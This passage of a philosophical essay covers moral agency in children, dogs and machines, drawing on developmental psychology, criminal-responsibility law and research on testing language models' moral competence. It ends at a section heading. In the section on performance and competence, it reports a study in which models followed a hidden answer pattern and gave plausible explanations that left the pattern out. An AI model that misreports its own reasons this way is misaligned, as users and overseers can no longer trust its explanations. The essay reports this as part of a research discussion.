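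Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found that three-year-olds also distinguish morality from convention when they protest. In their 2012 experiments, children objected to harmful acts whoever did them, but corrected mistakes in a game only if the player belonged to their own group. But a later experiment by Schmidt and colleagues found that three-year-olds may protest after seeing an adult do something only once, with no sign of a rule. So a three-year-old's "you can't do that!" is poor evidence by itself that she has understood a reason.

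### Accidents and intentions

Piaget's stories about the cups made it hard for young children to show what they knew. John meant no harm but broke more cups than Henry, and a child had to remember each boy's motive through a story that ended with a crash. In 1980 Sharon Nelson used simpler stories in which a boy throws a ball to a friend, either because he wants to play or because he is angry. The friend either catches it or gets hit on the head. When pictures made the motive plain, even three-year-olds took it into account, though the outcome still mattered a lot to them.

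The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2016 Gavin Nobes and colleagues told 169 people, adults and children aged four to eight, stories about accidents and failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers asked whether the act was acceptable, as earlier experiments had, even the adults judged almost entirely by the outcome. When the researchers reworded the question, four- and five-year-olds gave intention and outcome about equal weight, and children from the age of five or six relied mainly on intention.

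Some of the change with age seems to be real. In 2011 Melanie Killen and colleagues told 162 children aged about three to seven about a child who throws away a paper bag while tidying up, without knowing that it contains a classmate's cupcake. Children who did not yet understand that people can have false beliefs were more likely to say that the tidier had meant harm. Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported in 2013 that, between the ages of four and eight, children begin to use intentions to judge whether someone was naughty before they use them to decide on a punishment. A five-year-old may therefore agree that someone caused harm by accident and still want that person punished.

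### The happy thief

In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children of four, six and eight about a child who steals another child's sweets. Four-year-olds generally know that stealing is wrong, but most of those in the experiment thought the thief would feel good because he had got what he wanted. Psychologists call this the "happy victimiser" finding. Most of the eight-year-olds thought the thief would feel bad.

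Nunner-Winkler took this to mean that children learn what is wrong years before they come to care about it for its own sake. If so, a four-year-old would be rather like the man who knows that robbery is wrong but is unmoved. But the children were asked how a thief feels, and many thieves are pleased with what they have stolen. In 2003 Monika Keller and colleagues asked German and Portuguese children how they would feel if they had done it themselves, and the children were more likely to expect to feel bad. The finding is better evidence that young children overlook guilt when predicting someone else's feelings than that they feel none.

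### Less obvious kinds of theft

A child who objects when somebody grabs a toy may not yet recognize the theft of an idea, which its owner still has after someone copies it. In 2011 Kristina Olson and Alex Shaw asked children about characters who either drew their own picture or copied someone else's idea. Five- and six-year-olds thought worse of the copier, and some gave the copying as their reason, but three- and four-year-olds did not mind it. Extending an objection from toys to ideas is a small example of moral intelligence, and it seems to begin about two years after children first protest at the theft of somebody else's things.

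Progress is not always steady after that. Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel asked children and teenagers about a boy who sees a passenger on a bus drop a banknote without noticing. Most children of about eight and most sixteen-year-olds said it would be wrong for him to keep the money, but those of about thirteen were more likely to think he could. Nucci and Turiel thought the younger teenagers had noticed a complication that eight-year-olds overlook, that the boy did not take the money from anyone, but had not yet learned how much weight to give it.

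Children first manage the simplest of the things Priya had to do when she saw the timesheet. By about three, they notice an obvious harm and treat it as a reason to object. They take several more years to recognise wrongs without an obvious victim and to excuse honest mistakes reliably. In their teens, they are still learning to weigh competing considerations. Kohlberg was right that moral reasoning keeps improving for a long time, but wrong that young children reason only about punishments and rewards.

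### Thinking about one's own reasons

Nailer uses a different ability to date the beginnings of moral agency. He builds on the psychologist Josef Perner, who distinguished three levels of mental representation. At the first, a child represents the world as it is. At the second, which Perner called secondary representation, she can also imagine how things might be, as when she pretends that a banana is a telephone. At the third, metarepresentation, she understands that thoughts represent the world and can be wrong.

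He ties basic moral agency to desires about other people's mental states because he thinks caring about their welfare, autonomy or fair treatment always involves such desires. A toddler who wants her crying brother to feel better must be able to think of a feeling he does not yet have, which requires secondary representation. The usual signs of this ability, pretend play and recognising oneself in a mirror, both tend to appear at around 18 months.

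The more demanding kind, which Nailer calls flexible moral agency, is the ability to guide one's behaviour by moral reasons. A child may be moved by her brother's tears without thinking of them as a reason. To be guided by that reason, Nailer argues, she has to represent it as a reason, which requires thinking about her own thinking, or metarepresentation. She can then justify what she did, or decide that her reason was a poor one and try to do better. Nailer dates metarepresentation from children's success at tasks that require them to understand false beliefs or hold back an impulse. He therefore sets the minimum age at about three and a half, though he allows for individual variation, including later development in some children with autism or delayed language.

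The timing fits other research fairly well. When Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies of false belief in 2001, they found that children began to answer correctly more often than not at a little under four. But a girl who passes such a test may understand that her brother is looking for his chocolate in the wrong cupboard without ever having asked whether wanting the chocolate is a good enough reason to take it. Three and a half is therefore best taken as Nailer states it, as the earliest age at which this kind of agency could begin. A child who has only just met his requirement, which resembles Korsgaard's reflection condition, would still miss many wrongs that an adult would recognise.

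Arpaly told him in conversation that she thought children become moral agents around the time they begin to use "it's not fair" correctly.

### What a court has to prove

English common law also treated responsibility as something that children grow into. A child under seven could not commit a crime. The law presumed that a child between seven and fourteen was *doli incapax*, incapable of forming criminal intent, but the prosecution could rebut this by proving that the child had acted with the usual guilty intention and had known that the act was seriously wrong, not merely naughty. Proving the act alone was not enough, however shocking it was.

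In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1995, the police had found a twelve-year-old holding a motorcycle while another boy worked on its chain with a crowbar. The twelve-year-old ran away, and the magistrates inferred that he had known he was doing something seriously wrong. The Lords held that running away did not prove this, because children also run away when they have only been naughty. Running away may show only that a child expects trouble, and the same may be true of a scolded dog's guilty look.

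Two years earlier, the prosecution had to rebut the same presumption for Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, the boys who killed James Bulger. Parliament abolished the presumption for England and Wales in 1998, so courts there no longer have to ask whether a ten-year-old knew his act was seriously wrong.

Australian courts still ask whether a child understood that an act was morally wrong. In *RP v The Queen* (2016), the country's High Court held that the prosecution must prove this understanding, and that it depends on how far the particular child has developed. The ruling had a large effect in New South Wales, where courts found the charges proven for 76 per cent of defendants aged 10 to 13 in the year before the decision and for 16 per cent seven years later, according to the state's Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research. Other changes may have contributed to the fall, but prosecutors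 evidently find it hard to prove what children this young understood.

The legal test resembles the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Many four-year-olds know that hitting is wrong by that standard, but no country in the table below would prosecute a four-year-old under its ordinary criminal law, except perhaps the United States, in states that set no minimum age.

| Jurisdiction | Minimum age in 2026 | Special provisions |
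|---|---|---|
| India | 7 | Under 12, a child is responsible only if mature enough to judge the nature and consequences of the act |
| England and Wales | 10 | None for children of 10 and over who lack understanding |
| Australia, in federal law and most states | 10 | The prosecution must rebut *doli incapax* for children under 14 |
| Scotland | 12 | |
| Canada | 12 | |
| Japan | 14 | |
| China | 14 | 12 for some killings and very grave injuries, if the highest prosecutor's office approves |
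| Germany | 14 | Under 18, the court must find the young person mature enough to see the wrong and to act on that insight |
| United States | No single age | About half the states set no minimum for juvenile courts |

Governments also change the minimum age of criminal responsibility for reasons that have little to do with child development. Australia's Northern Territory raised its minimum age from 10 to 12 in 2023 and lowered it back to 10 the next year, after an election in which youth crime was a major issue. The Swedish government said in 2025 that it wanted to lower the age from 15 to 13 for the most serious crimes, because gangs were recruiting children.

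In its *General Comment No. 24* (2019), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged countries to set the minimum age of criminal responsibility at 14 or higher, and commended those that had chosen 15 or 16. The committee argued that the capacity for abstract reasoning is still developing at 12 and 13, so children of that age are unlikely to understand the impact of their actions or to follow criminal proceedings. It also criticised the rebuttable presumption that children between a lower and a higher age are not criminally responsible, which it thought had failed to protect children in practice.

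The committee's claim about understanding is too sweeping if it means that a twelve-year-old cannot see what is wrong with robbery. Limited self-control is a better argument for a higher minimum age. Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and reported in 2019 that the ability to reason in calm conditions reached adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint and related traits kept maturing past 18. German law requires courts to consider both whether a young person understood that an act was wrong and whether he could act on that understanding. This comes closest to Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between recognising reasons and reacting to them. A higher minimum age can also be justified without reference to guilt, because a trial can harm even a child who fully deserves reproach.

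### Blame as teaching

Parents praise and blame children before the age of fourteen, or even three and a half. Delon explains this by what children will become. Unlike dogs, they need other people to bring them into the practice of holding one another accountable, and the standards we apply to them depend partly on what they are starting to be. A father who tells a two-year-old that she has been unkind is treating her as slightly more responsible than she is, in the hope that she will become that responsible.

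There is some evidence that this works. In 1975 Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen compared ways to stop ten- and eleven-year-olds in Chicago from littering. Adults repeatedly told one class that they were tidy and another that they ought to be. The class told it was tidy littered less, and the improvement lasted longer. But the study covered only a few classes, and tidiness is hardly a moral matter. In 2014 Christopher Bryan and colleagues found that children aged three to six helped more when an adult had talked to them about "being a helper" rather than "helping". Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues later showed that the "helper" wording can backfire, because children who heard it were more easily discouraged when they tried to help and failed.

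What an adult says when blaming a child probably matters more than the blame itself. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished discipline that relies on a parent's power from induction, in which the parent points out how the act has affected someone else. Children whose parents use induction tend to feel more guilt over wrongs and show more concern for others. This may be partly because it is easier to explain things to a considerate child. But induction, unlike a smack, also directs a child's attention to the facts that make an act wrong. A girl who hears "he's crying because that was his" can apply that reason to the next case.

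Blaming a child who cannot yet grasp the reasons for a demand can sometimes be fair, though Wallace's principle might seem to forbid it. Nailer points out that "blame" can mean anything from a private judgement that someone is bad to a look, a reproach or full punishment, and that a justification for one need not justify the others. A mild reproach does a three-year-old little harm and may teach her a lot, so it can be fair even though she does not deserve to suffer. Using her as an example to frighten other children would be much harder to defend.

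A parent who only pretended to blame a child would still be managing her, much as the landlady manages the dog. A parent who really blames her asks for an answer and takes seriously whatever she can give. At three, the landlady's daughter may hand back the sandwich only because she has to. At six, she may protest that she thought it was hers, and her mother will have to consider whether that is true. If she takes a lodger's sandwich at fifteen, knowing whose it is, the lodger can resent it much as he would if an adult had taken it.

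## By what criteria is agency attributed to humans, animals and machines?

The lodger would resent the fifteen-year-old who took his sandwich, but if the robot took it, he would only complain to the manufacturer. To justify the difference, he needs criteria that apply to both, and to the dog and the three-year-old. Some philosophers base these criteria on a being's mental abilities, some on its outward conduct, and others on whether it takes part in the practice of holding one another responsible. Most assume that a moral agent must at least be able to act.

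### What makes behaviour an action

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing a goal or only acting out of habit. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell the difference. They gave rats one kind of food pellet for pressing a lever and another kind without their having to press it. They then made some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had earned, and others ill after they ate the other kind. When the rats got the lever back, it produced no food, so they could not learn anything new about what pressing it would bring. The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets still pressed less than the others. They had apparently combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

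The following year Adams reported that this flexibility can disappear with practice. After 500 rewarded presses instead of 100, rats went on pressing for food they no longer wanted. The same movement can therefore begin as an action and become a habit, as when someone heads to the office on a day off.

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson later argued that an animal's behaviour is a goal-directed action only if it depends on both the animal's desire for a result and its knowledge that the behaviour produces that result. Some behaviour that looks purposeful does not meet the second condition. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food bowl retreated twice as fast as they approached it, and came towards them if they walked away. The chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl.

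In 2008 Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Dickinson adapted the test for young children, replacing food with cartoon clips that the children could grow tired of. Once tired of a clip, children well over two switched to the response that produced a different one, but the youngest children, under two, did not. By this standard the landlady's three-year-old can act, and the dog probably can too.

Philosophers usually explain action in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the modern debate to Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. Donald Davidson added that the reason must cause the action. For example, a woman picks up the phone because she wants to chat and believes a friend is calling.

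The belief and desire must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would drop him. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire cause the man to fall, but he does not drop him intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how to describe the right kind of causation.

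Whether a robot can act depends on what counts as a belief. On one theory, beliefs are inner representations, so we would have to look inside the robot to find out whether it has any. On another, a being has a belief if crediting it with one is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems lack beliefs and desires on both theories and therefore do not act intentionally, though she thinks a machine could do so in principle.

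A thermostat detects the temperature and works towards a target, but few people would call it an agent, so behaviour alone can be a misleading criterion. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) suggest looking at how a system processes information. Some systems respond only to what is happening now. Others also respond to what happened earlier, but always by the same rules. Kagan and colleagues think that only systems whose own activity changes their rules can have agency. They rightly present this as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, since some noise-cancelling headphones seem to meet it. The condition might rule out a kitchen robot whose program never changes, but it could not establish that a robot that learns is an agent.

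### Criteria based on mental abilities

Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action" and requires it to have four abilities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding, for which she uses Hills's list. A being can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who followed a moral rulebook might recognise the right reasons, weigh them properly and act on them without understanding any of them.

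One worry about such lists is that philosophers draw them up with human adults in mind. To guard against this, Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people, though scientists do not understand how it works inside. If TJ seemed to meet every criterion, would it matter if its brain turned out to consist of gummy worms? Semler's approach is functionalist, meaning she cares about what a being's inner states do, not what they are made of.

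She also distinguishes what she calls deontic moral agents, whose acts can be morally wrong, from beings who can be responsible for their acts as well. Haksar's two-year-old, who ought not to kill but would not deserve to suffer for it, might be a deontic moral agent without being a responsible one.

### Criteria based on outward conduct

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed criteria for agency that do not depend on what goes on inside a dog or a robot, which is hard to find out. They count something as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A kitchen robot is interactive if it responds when its owner asks for lunch. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a prompt, for instance by starting to cook at noon. It is adaptable if experience can change the rules it works by, for instance if repeated complaints lead it to stop serving food that belongs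 to someone else. An agent is a moral agent, in their sense, if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. One of their examples is MENACE, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and contained coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random, then added or removed beads after the game according to the result. An observer who saw only the moves would say that MENACE learned to play better, while one who also saw the boxes and the instructions for the beads would say that it followed the same procedure throughout.

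Kagan and colleagues object to making agency depend on the observer's frame of reference, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of the system. Floridi and Sanders can answer that observers should choose a level of abstraction that suits their purpose and state which one they chose. That may be enough for an engineer, but the lodger wants to know whether the robot deserves his resentment, and it is hard to see how this could depend on which of its features he considers.

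Floridi and Sanders regard a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent because it saves lives, but not as morally responsible, since the search is a game to the dog. If a machine does harm, they recommend modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. They use "moral agent" for what most other philosophers would call a source of good or harm.

James Moor's classification of machines, published in 2006, avoids some of this confusion by distinguishing four kinds of ethical agent:

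- Ethical-impact agents have effects that matter morally. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced boys, some of them enslaved, in Qatar's camel races.
- Implicit ethical agents have safe or honest behaviour built into them. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is one.
- Explicit ethical agents represent ethical categories and use them to work out what to do.
- Full ethical agents can also justify their judgements, and have the consciousness, intentionality and free will that we usually attribute to adults.

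If its makers programmed the kitchen robot never to touch labelled food, it would be an implicit ethical agent. If it worked out from facts about ownership and consent that the sandwich was off limits, it would be an explicit one. Such reasoning is closer to moral intelligence, but the robot would still need to handle cases its makers had not foreseen. Moor classified the simpler machines by their effects and design, but for full ethical agents he returned to mental abilities as the criterion.

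### Criteria based on taking part in blame

Behdadi's *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* starts from Strawson's account of resentment and gratitude. On this approach, a being is a moral agent if it participates in a moral responsibility practice, whose members expect certain treatment from one another, react when someone falls short, and respond to those reactions. They don't need words for this. If somebody shoves you in a cafeteria queue, you may say "ouch" and glare at him, and he may look surprised and raise his open hands. Behdadi counts this exchange as asking for a reason and giving one.

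A dog invites another to play by bowing, with its front legs down and its rear in the air. Stronger dogs bite more gently than they could and roll onto their backs to let weaker ones win. If one bites too hard, the other may stop and cock its head, and the biter may bow before they start again. Dogs avoid or chase away persistent offenders but are lenient with puppies. Behdadi interprets the pause as a demand for an explanation, the biter's bow as an apology, and the leniency as an exemption like the one people give young children.

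Behdadi argues that the resemblance between people and dogs is more than superficial, because both live in groups that depend on cooperation and both have come to internalise norms. Dogs' play seldom turns into fighting, even when the dogs differ greatly in size. If dogs held back only because they feared retaliation, a large dog would have no reason to be gentle with a small one. But a large dog might be gentle because it wants the game to continue, which is a motive distinct from both fear of punishment and respect for a norm.

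The evidence on play bows is also mixed. In 1995 Marc Bekoff reported that young dogs, wolves and coyotes tended to bow just before or after bites that a partner could easily misread. In 2016 Sarah-Elizabeth Byosiere and colleagues found that bows by adult pet dogs mostly came after a pause and restarted the game. They found little sign that the dogs used bows to clear up misunderstandings about rough behaviour.

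Someone who favours criteria based on mental abilities can object that behaving as the norms require is not enough, since a moral agent must also know what it is doing and control it. Behdadi replies that people often make moral judgements automatically, and that the reasons they give afterwards often differ from what actually moved them. This shows that people deliberate less than philosophers assumed, but someone who judges automatically may still be able to reconsider later. Behdadi also says that participants must be able to recognise norms, internalise them and respond intelligibly to criticism. These are abilities too, so the disagreement is partly about which abilities matter and how we can detect them.

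### Where the verdicts differ

| | Mental abilities (Semler) | Outward conduct (Floridi and Sanders) | Taking part in blame (Behdadi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Not a moral agent, for lack of moral concepts | Moral agent, since it learns and can do good or harm | Probably a moral agent among dogs |
| Three-year-old | Not yet, though she has some moral concepts | Moral agent | Not yet a full participant |
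| Adult | Moral agent | Moral agent | Moral agent |
| Kitchen robot | Not a moral agent, unless it has beliefs and moral understanding | Moral agent, if it learns from experience | Not a moral agent, unless it can answer for what it does |

Floridi and Sanders attribute agency most readily, but mainly because they require less for it. Like Semler, they would not blame the dog or the robot.

The verdicts based on participation are more surprising, because an adult dog seems to count as a moral agent while a three-year-old who protests when a puppet takes someone else's property is exempted. Behdadi judges each by the practices of its own community, and the human practices are more demanding. A defender of this approach could say that the child is already a moral agent among other children, or partly one among adults. The dog's standing among dogs does not carry over to a human home, since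 the norms of dog play don't cover who owns a sandwich on the table. Behdadi leaves open how far dogs can participate in human practices.

Suppose a later robot answers complaints, apologises convincingly, and objects when the family blames it for something the dog did. After a few years the family might treat it as a family member. If participation is the criterion, there would then be a good case for calling the robot a moral agent. Semler would still ask whether it had beliefs and understood its own apologies. Behdadi and Christian Munthe argued in 2020 that philosophers should spend less time on that question and more on how far we ought to include machines in our practices. But whether we ought to include the robot depends partly on whether it understands what it is apologising for.

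The law already treats some entities as agents without deciding whether they are moral agents. A company, for example, can sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Fourie separates legal from moral agency, so lawmakers could consider giving AI systems legal status without first settling whether those systems are moral agents. If a court one day ordered a robot to pay compensation, that would not show that the robot had done something morally wrong.

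### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Many philosophers think a robot without feelings could not be a moral agent, whatever else it could do. They mean a robot without phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, such as the way a burn hurts. A being has access consciousness, by contrast, if its memory and reasoning can use the information in its mental states. Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness but denies that they need to feel anything.

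Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that moral agents must be able to deliberate and to understand moral requirements, and that only a conscious being can do either. He also thought it makes no sense to punish something that cannot find punishment unpleasant. Carissa Véliz made a related argument in *Moral Zombies* (2021). A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experiences. Véliz compared algorithms to zombies because algorithms may do what a moral agent would do without feeling moved by any moral reason. She allowed that we can sympathise with kinds of pain we have never felt, but thought we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are.

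Semler replies by going through the abilities on her list. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, but the belief can still lead a traveller to pack her passport. A being that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. People also understand the moral importance of many things they have not experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and we can see that hurting an octopus is wrong even if we have no idea what its pain is like.

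Semler then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why it acted and why the act was wrong, and it offers the victim compensation. She thinks anyone who denies that the zombie is responsible must say what it lacks.

Véliz could say that a being without feelings has no experience of things going badly. The people in Semler's examples have all felt something, as she acknowledges, and they may draw on this when they think about refugees or octopuses. A being that had never felt anything might know that pain is bad only as you might know from a trusted priest that an act is wrong, without understanding why. Semler could answer that the being could give a reason, namely that people in pain want it to stop. But if we asked why it matters whether people get what they want, it is less clear that the being could say more than it had been told.

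This gap matters more for cruelty than for theft. The waiters whose manager shortened their hours felt nothing at the time because they did not know. Seeing that he wronged them requires understanding work, agreement and what people are owed. Véliz would need a further argument to show that nobody could understand these without having felt pain. A being without feelings might therefore grasp some moral concepts much better than others. Semler admits that her case is speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

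Himma's point about punishment is harder to answer. Semler accepts that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place for a being that cannot be happy. Such a being could not feel guilty or suffer a penalty either, so some of the praise and blame that applies to adults would not apply to it. It might then be a moral agent but not a full one. In her thesis, Semler similarly argues that a lack of consciousness would keep a machine out of certain roles in the moral community but would not stop it from being a moral agent.

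### How people attribute minds

Psychologists have studied which beings ordinary people think can deserve blame. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published an online survey that drew about 2,400 responses. Respondents compared 13 characters two at a time, judging, for example, which was more capable of feeling pain or making plans. The characters included a baby, a five-year-old girl, a dog, an adult man, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet.

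The answers varied along two main dimensions: "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "agency", which included self-control, planning, memory and morality. Respondents thought that the baby and the dog had a lot of experience but little agency, that the robot had some agency but hardly any experience, and that adults had plenty of both. The more agency they saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82). The more experience they saw in it, the more they wanted to avoid harming it (a correlation of 0.85).

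People therefore seem to connect blame with abilities like Semler's, and feelings with the right not to be hurt. But morality was one of the abilities that made up "agency", so the researchers had partly built in its connection with punishment. Desire fell under "experience", although philosophers usually treat it as part of what makes something an agent.

Later researchers questioned whether there are only two dimensions. Comparing characters as different as a dog, God and a corpse may hide distinctions that people draw within a single mind. In 2017 Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman asked about 1,400 American adults to judge one or two beings, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 abilities. They found three dimensions, which they named body, heart and mind. Telling right from wrong belonged to the heart, along with guilt, pride and love, while perceiving and remembering belonged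 to the mind. This suggests that people may not separate moral ability from feeling as neatly as the earlier survey implied. In 2019 Bertram Malle also found at least three dimensions, one of which combined moral abilities with planning and self-control.

People also seem to infer moral qualities from intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments with about 3,900 participants. In one, participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI that began with very low intelligence or very low morality and then rapidly improved. When intelligence increased, participants' ratings of morality rose by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale for OmegaAI and about 0.2 for Tom.

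Some of this increase was reasonable, since the researchers defined morality partly as the ability to make good decisions. But in later experiments they asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation, and participants attributed more of both to agents that were better at achieving their goals. Being good at achieving goals doesn't show that an agent is morally motivated, since a swindler needs that ability too. If people judge machines this way, their impression that a clever machine is a moral agent is poor evidence that it is one.

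### A threshold or a matter of degree?

Simoneau-Gilbert thinks we should not look for a line between moral agents and everyone else. One of the main views she criticizes is Korsgaard's, which requires moral agents to be capable of reflective self-government. Children under about nine tend to see harming members of another group as more like breaking a convention, so they do not yet treat the rule against harm as universal. If moral agency requires treating moral rules as universal, a five-year-old who looks after her classmates is not acting morally. Korsgaard could lower the requirement to include older children, but she would then have to explain why adults are still more competent than those children. If she raises it to exclude them, she has to say when in adulthood people meet it.

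Simoneau-Gilbert also argues that partial responsibility covers fewer acts, rejecting Rowlands's suggestion that a partly responsible animal would deserve a milder punishment for everything it did. She borrows an example from Paul Shapiro, who would hold a four-year-old responsible for hitting his sister but not for loudly pointing out a disabled person in the street, because the child can't be expected to see how this could hurt. Baďurová (2024), in *Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise accepts that a dog that steals a sandwich can be blameworthy, but thinks its moral agency is probably at a lower level than a human's.

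A line between full moral agents and others may exist even if nobody can say exactly where it falls, just as there are boys and men although nobody can name the day a boy becomes a man. People can also have equal status even though the abilities behind it vary. John Rawls compared this to being inside a circle, since a point near the edge is just as much inside as the point at the centre. Two adults who differ greatly in moral insight may both be full moral agents, provided that both have enough of it.

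A view without any threshold also has problems. Simoneau-Gilbert separates moral agency from moral responsibility, which allows her to place newborn babies at the lowest degree of moral agency. Her reason is that they become distressed when others are, and so have some access to the fact that suffering is bad. But if a baby who cries on hearing another baby cry is a moral agent, we can no longer tell from someone's being a moral agent whether we can expect anything of them. It seems better to say that the abilities come in degrees, and that each demand requires enough of them to understand and meet it.

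A high threshold for moral agency would exclude many adults with cognitive disabilities altogether. Exempting people protects them from unfair blame, but it can also lead others to manage them instead of arguing with them, and to ignore their apologies and complaints. In 2009 David Shoemaker observed that people who know and work with adults with mild intellectual disabilities regard them as obvious members of the moral community, though not full members. A man with such a disability may know that taking his housemate's money is stealing, but not realise that a friend who asks to "borrow" his bank account is using it to move stolen money. It would be fair to blame him for stealing from his housemate but not for helping the friend.

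American courts also recognize degrees of culpability. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled out the death penalty for people with intellectual disabilities. It held that they are less culpable, partly because they find it harder to reason, control their impulses and understand how other people react. They can still be punished, because they often know the difference between right and wrong.

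## Do current AI systems have moral intelligence?

The man with a mild intellectual disability could have asked a chatbot whether to let his friend "borrow" his bank account. The answer would very probably have warned him about stolen money, and it could have explained who would suffer. It would seem to show more knowledge than he has, but it may only repeat what people have written about a common fraud. The chatbot has moral intelligence only if it can also apply moral concepts to cases that nobody has described for it.

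### How a language model learns moral words

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that continue a text. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

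Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. Developers don't give the model a definition of theft, but it can better predict how a story about a missing bicycle continues if it has learned that owners get angry, that thieves make excuses, and that an angry accuser becomes embarrassed on learning that the bicycle belonged to the person who took it. In post-training, developers reward answers that people or other models rate highly, such as a refusal to help with fraud, so that similar answers become more likely.

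Post-training resembles the way the landlady trained her dog, except that the dog began with no information about property, while the model has already processed many arguments about who owned what. In this respect the model is more like a child who is scolded but also hears the reasons, so post-training doesn't by itself count against its understanding. Whether it understands depends on whether it has learned to respond to ownership and consent or only to the words that usually accompany them.

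### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). Joshua May, a philosopher and coauthor, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that a model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate answers, and has moral competence if it produces them based on morally relevant considerations. Moral intelligence is close to competence in this sense.

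Haas and colleagues think it is hard to test for competence partly because of the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling real moral reasoning from reproduced patterns in the training text. Priya had never heard of anyone using a timesheet to steal, but a language model has probably processed court reports, union leaflets and news stories about it. If the model calls the manager a thief, it may have worked this out as Priya did, or it may be reproducing a pattern from those texts. Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to invent cases that are new to every model, designed so that a model cannot guess the expected answer. Their own example involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

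Another difficulty is what Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality, which means that whether a detail matters depends on the rest of the case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week never matters. They propose varying many relevant and irrelevant details to see which ones change a model's answer. This is a larger version of the tests that distinguish a trained dog from an adult who understands theft.

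They also point out that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so some questions have no single correct answer to score against. They call this the problem of pluralism and suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. The problem is serious for a case like the borrowed film password, but much less so for the stolen bicycle.

Asking a model to explain itself does not solve the facsimile problem. Unlike Sorell's scribbling child, who could not answer questions about his marks, a language model will answer follow-up questions, but it may produce those answers the same way it produced the first. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions and gave plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of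 Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent language, as people see faces in clouds, though they add that not every such impression is mistaken. People misreport their reasons too, so a misleading explanation does not prove that the model understood nothing.

### Noticing what matters

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise existing tests for mainly checking whether a model's answers match human judgements. Such tests can also make the task too easy. Priya began by noticing that half an hour was missing from each shift, but in a typical test case the writer has already picked out the facts that matter, left out the rest, and used words like "steal" or "lie".

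*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people, both with and without this help. It began with 12 cases from published research, for which six models and some members of the public said which facts mattered morally, how much and why, what conclusion followed, and what further information would be useful. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any question, and four did better at identifying the relevant facts. GPT-4o had the largest advantage on that question, 0.33 in log-odds, which means a judge would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

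The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection, with the morally loaded words removed and irrelevant detail added around the relevant facts. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three no longer did better. Judges would have preferred the answer of the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 41 per cent of the time. But the models did about as well as people at justifying their choice of facts and drawing conclusions from those facts.

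This suggests that the models were worse at noticing than at reasoning. But the new cases also lacked the moral vocabulary of the old ones, included more irrelevant detail, and kept the models from drawing on remembered discussions. Any of these differences could explain the worse results. The judges' ratings are also open to doubt, because they rated professional philosophers no higher than the public on any question. Either philosophers have no advantage at this task or the judges could not recognise a better answer.

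### A dispute about scoring

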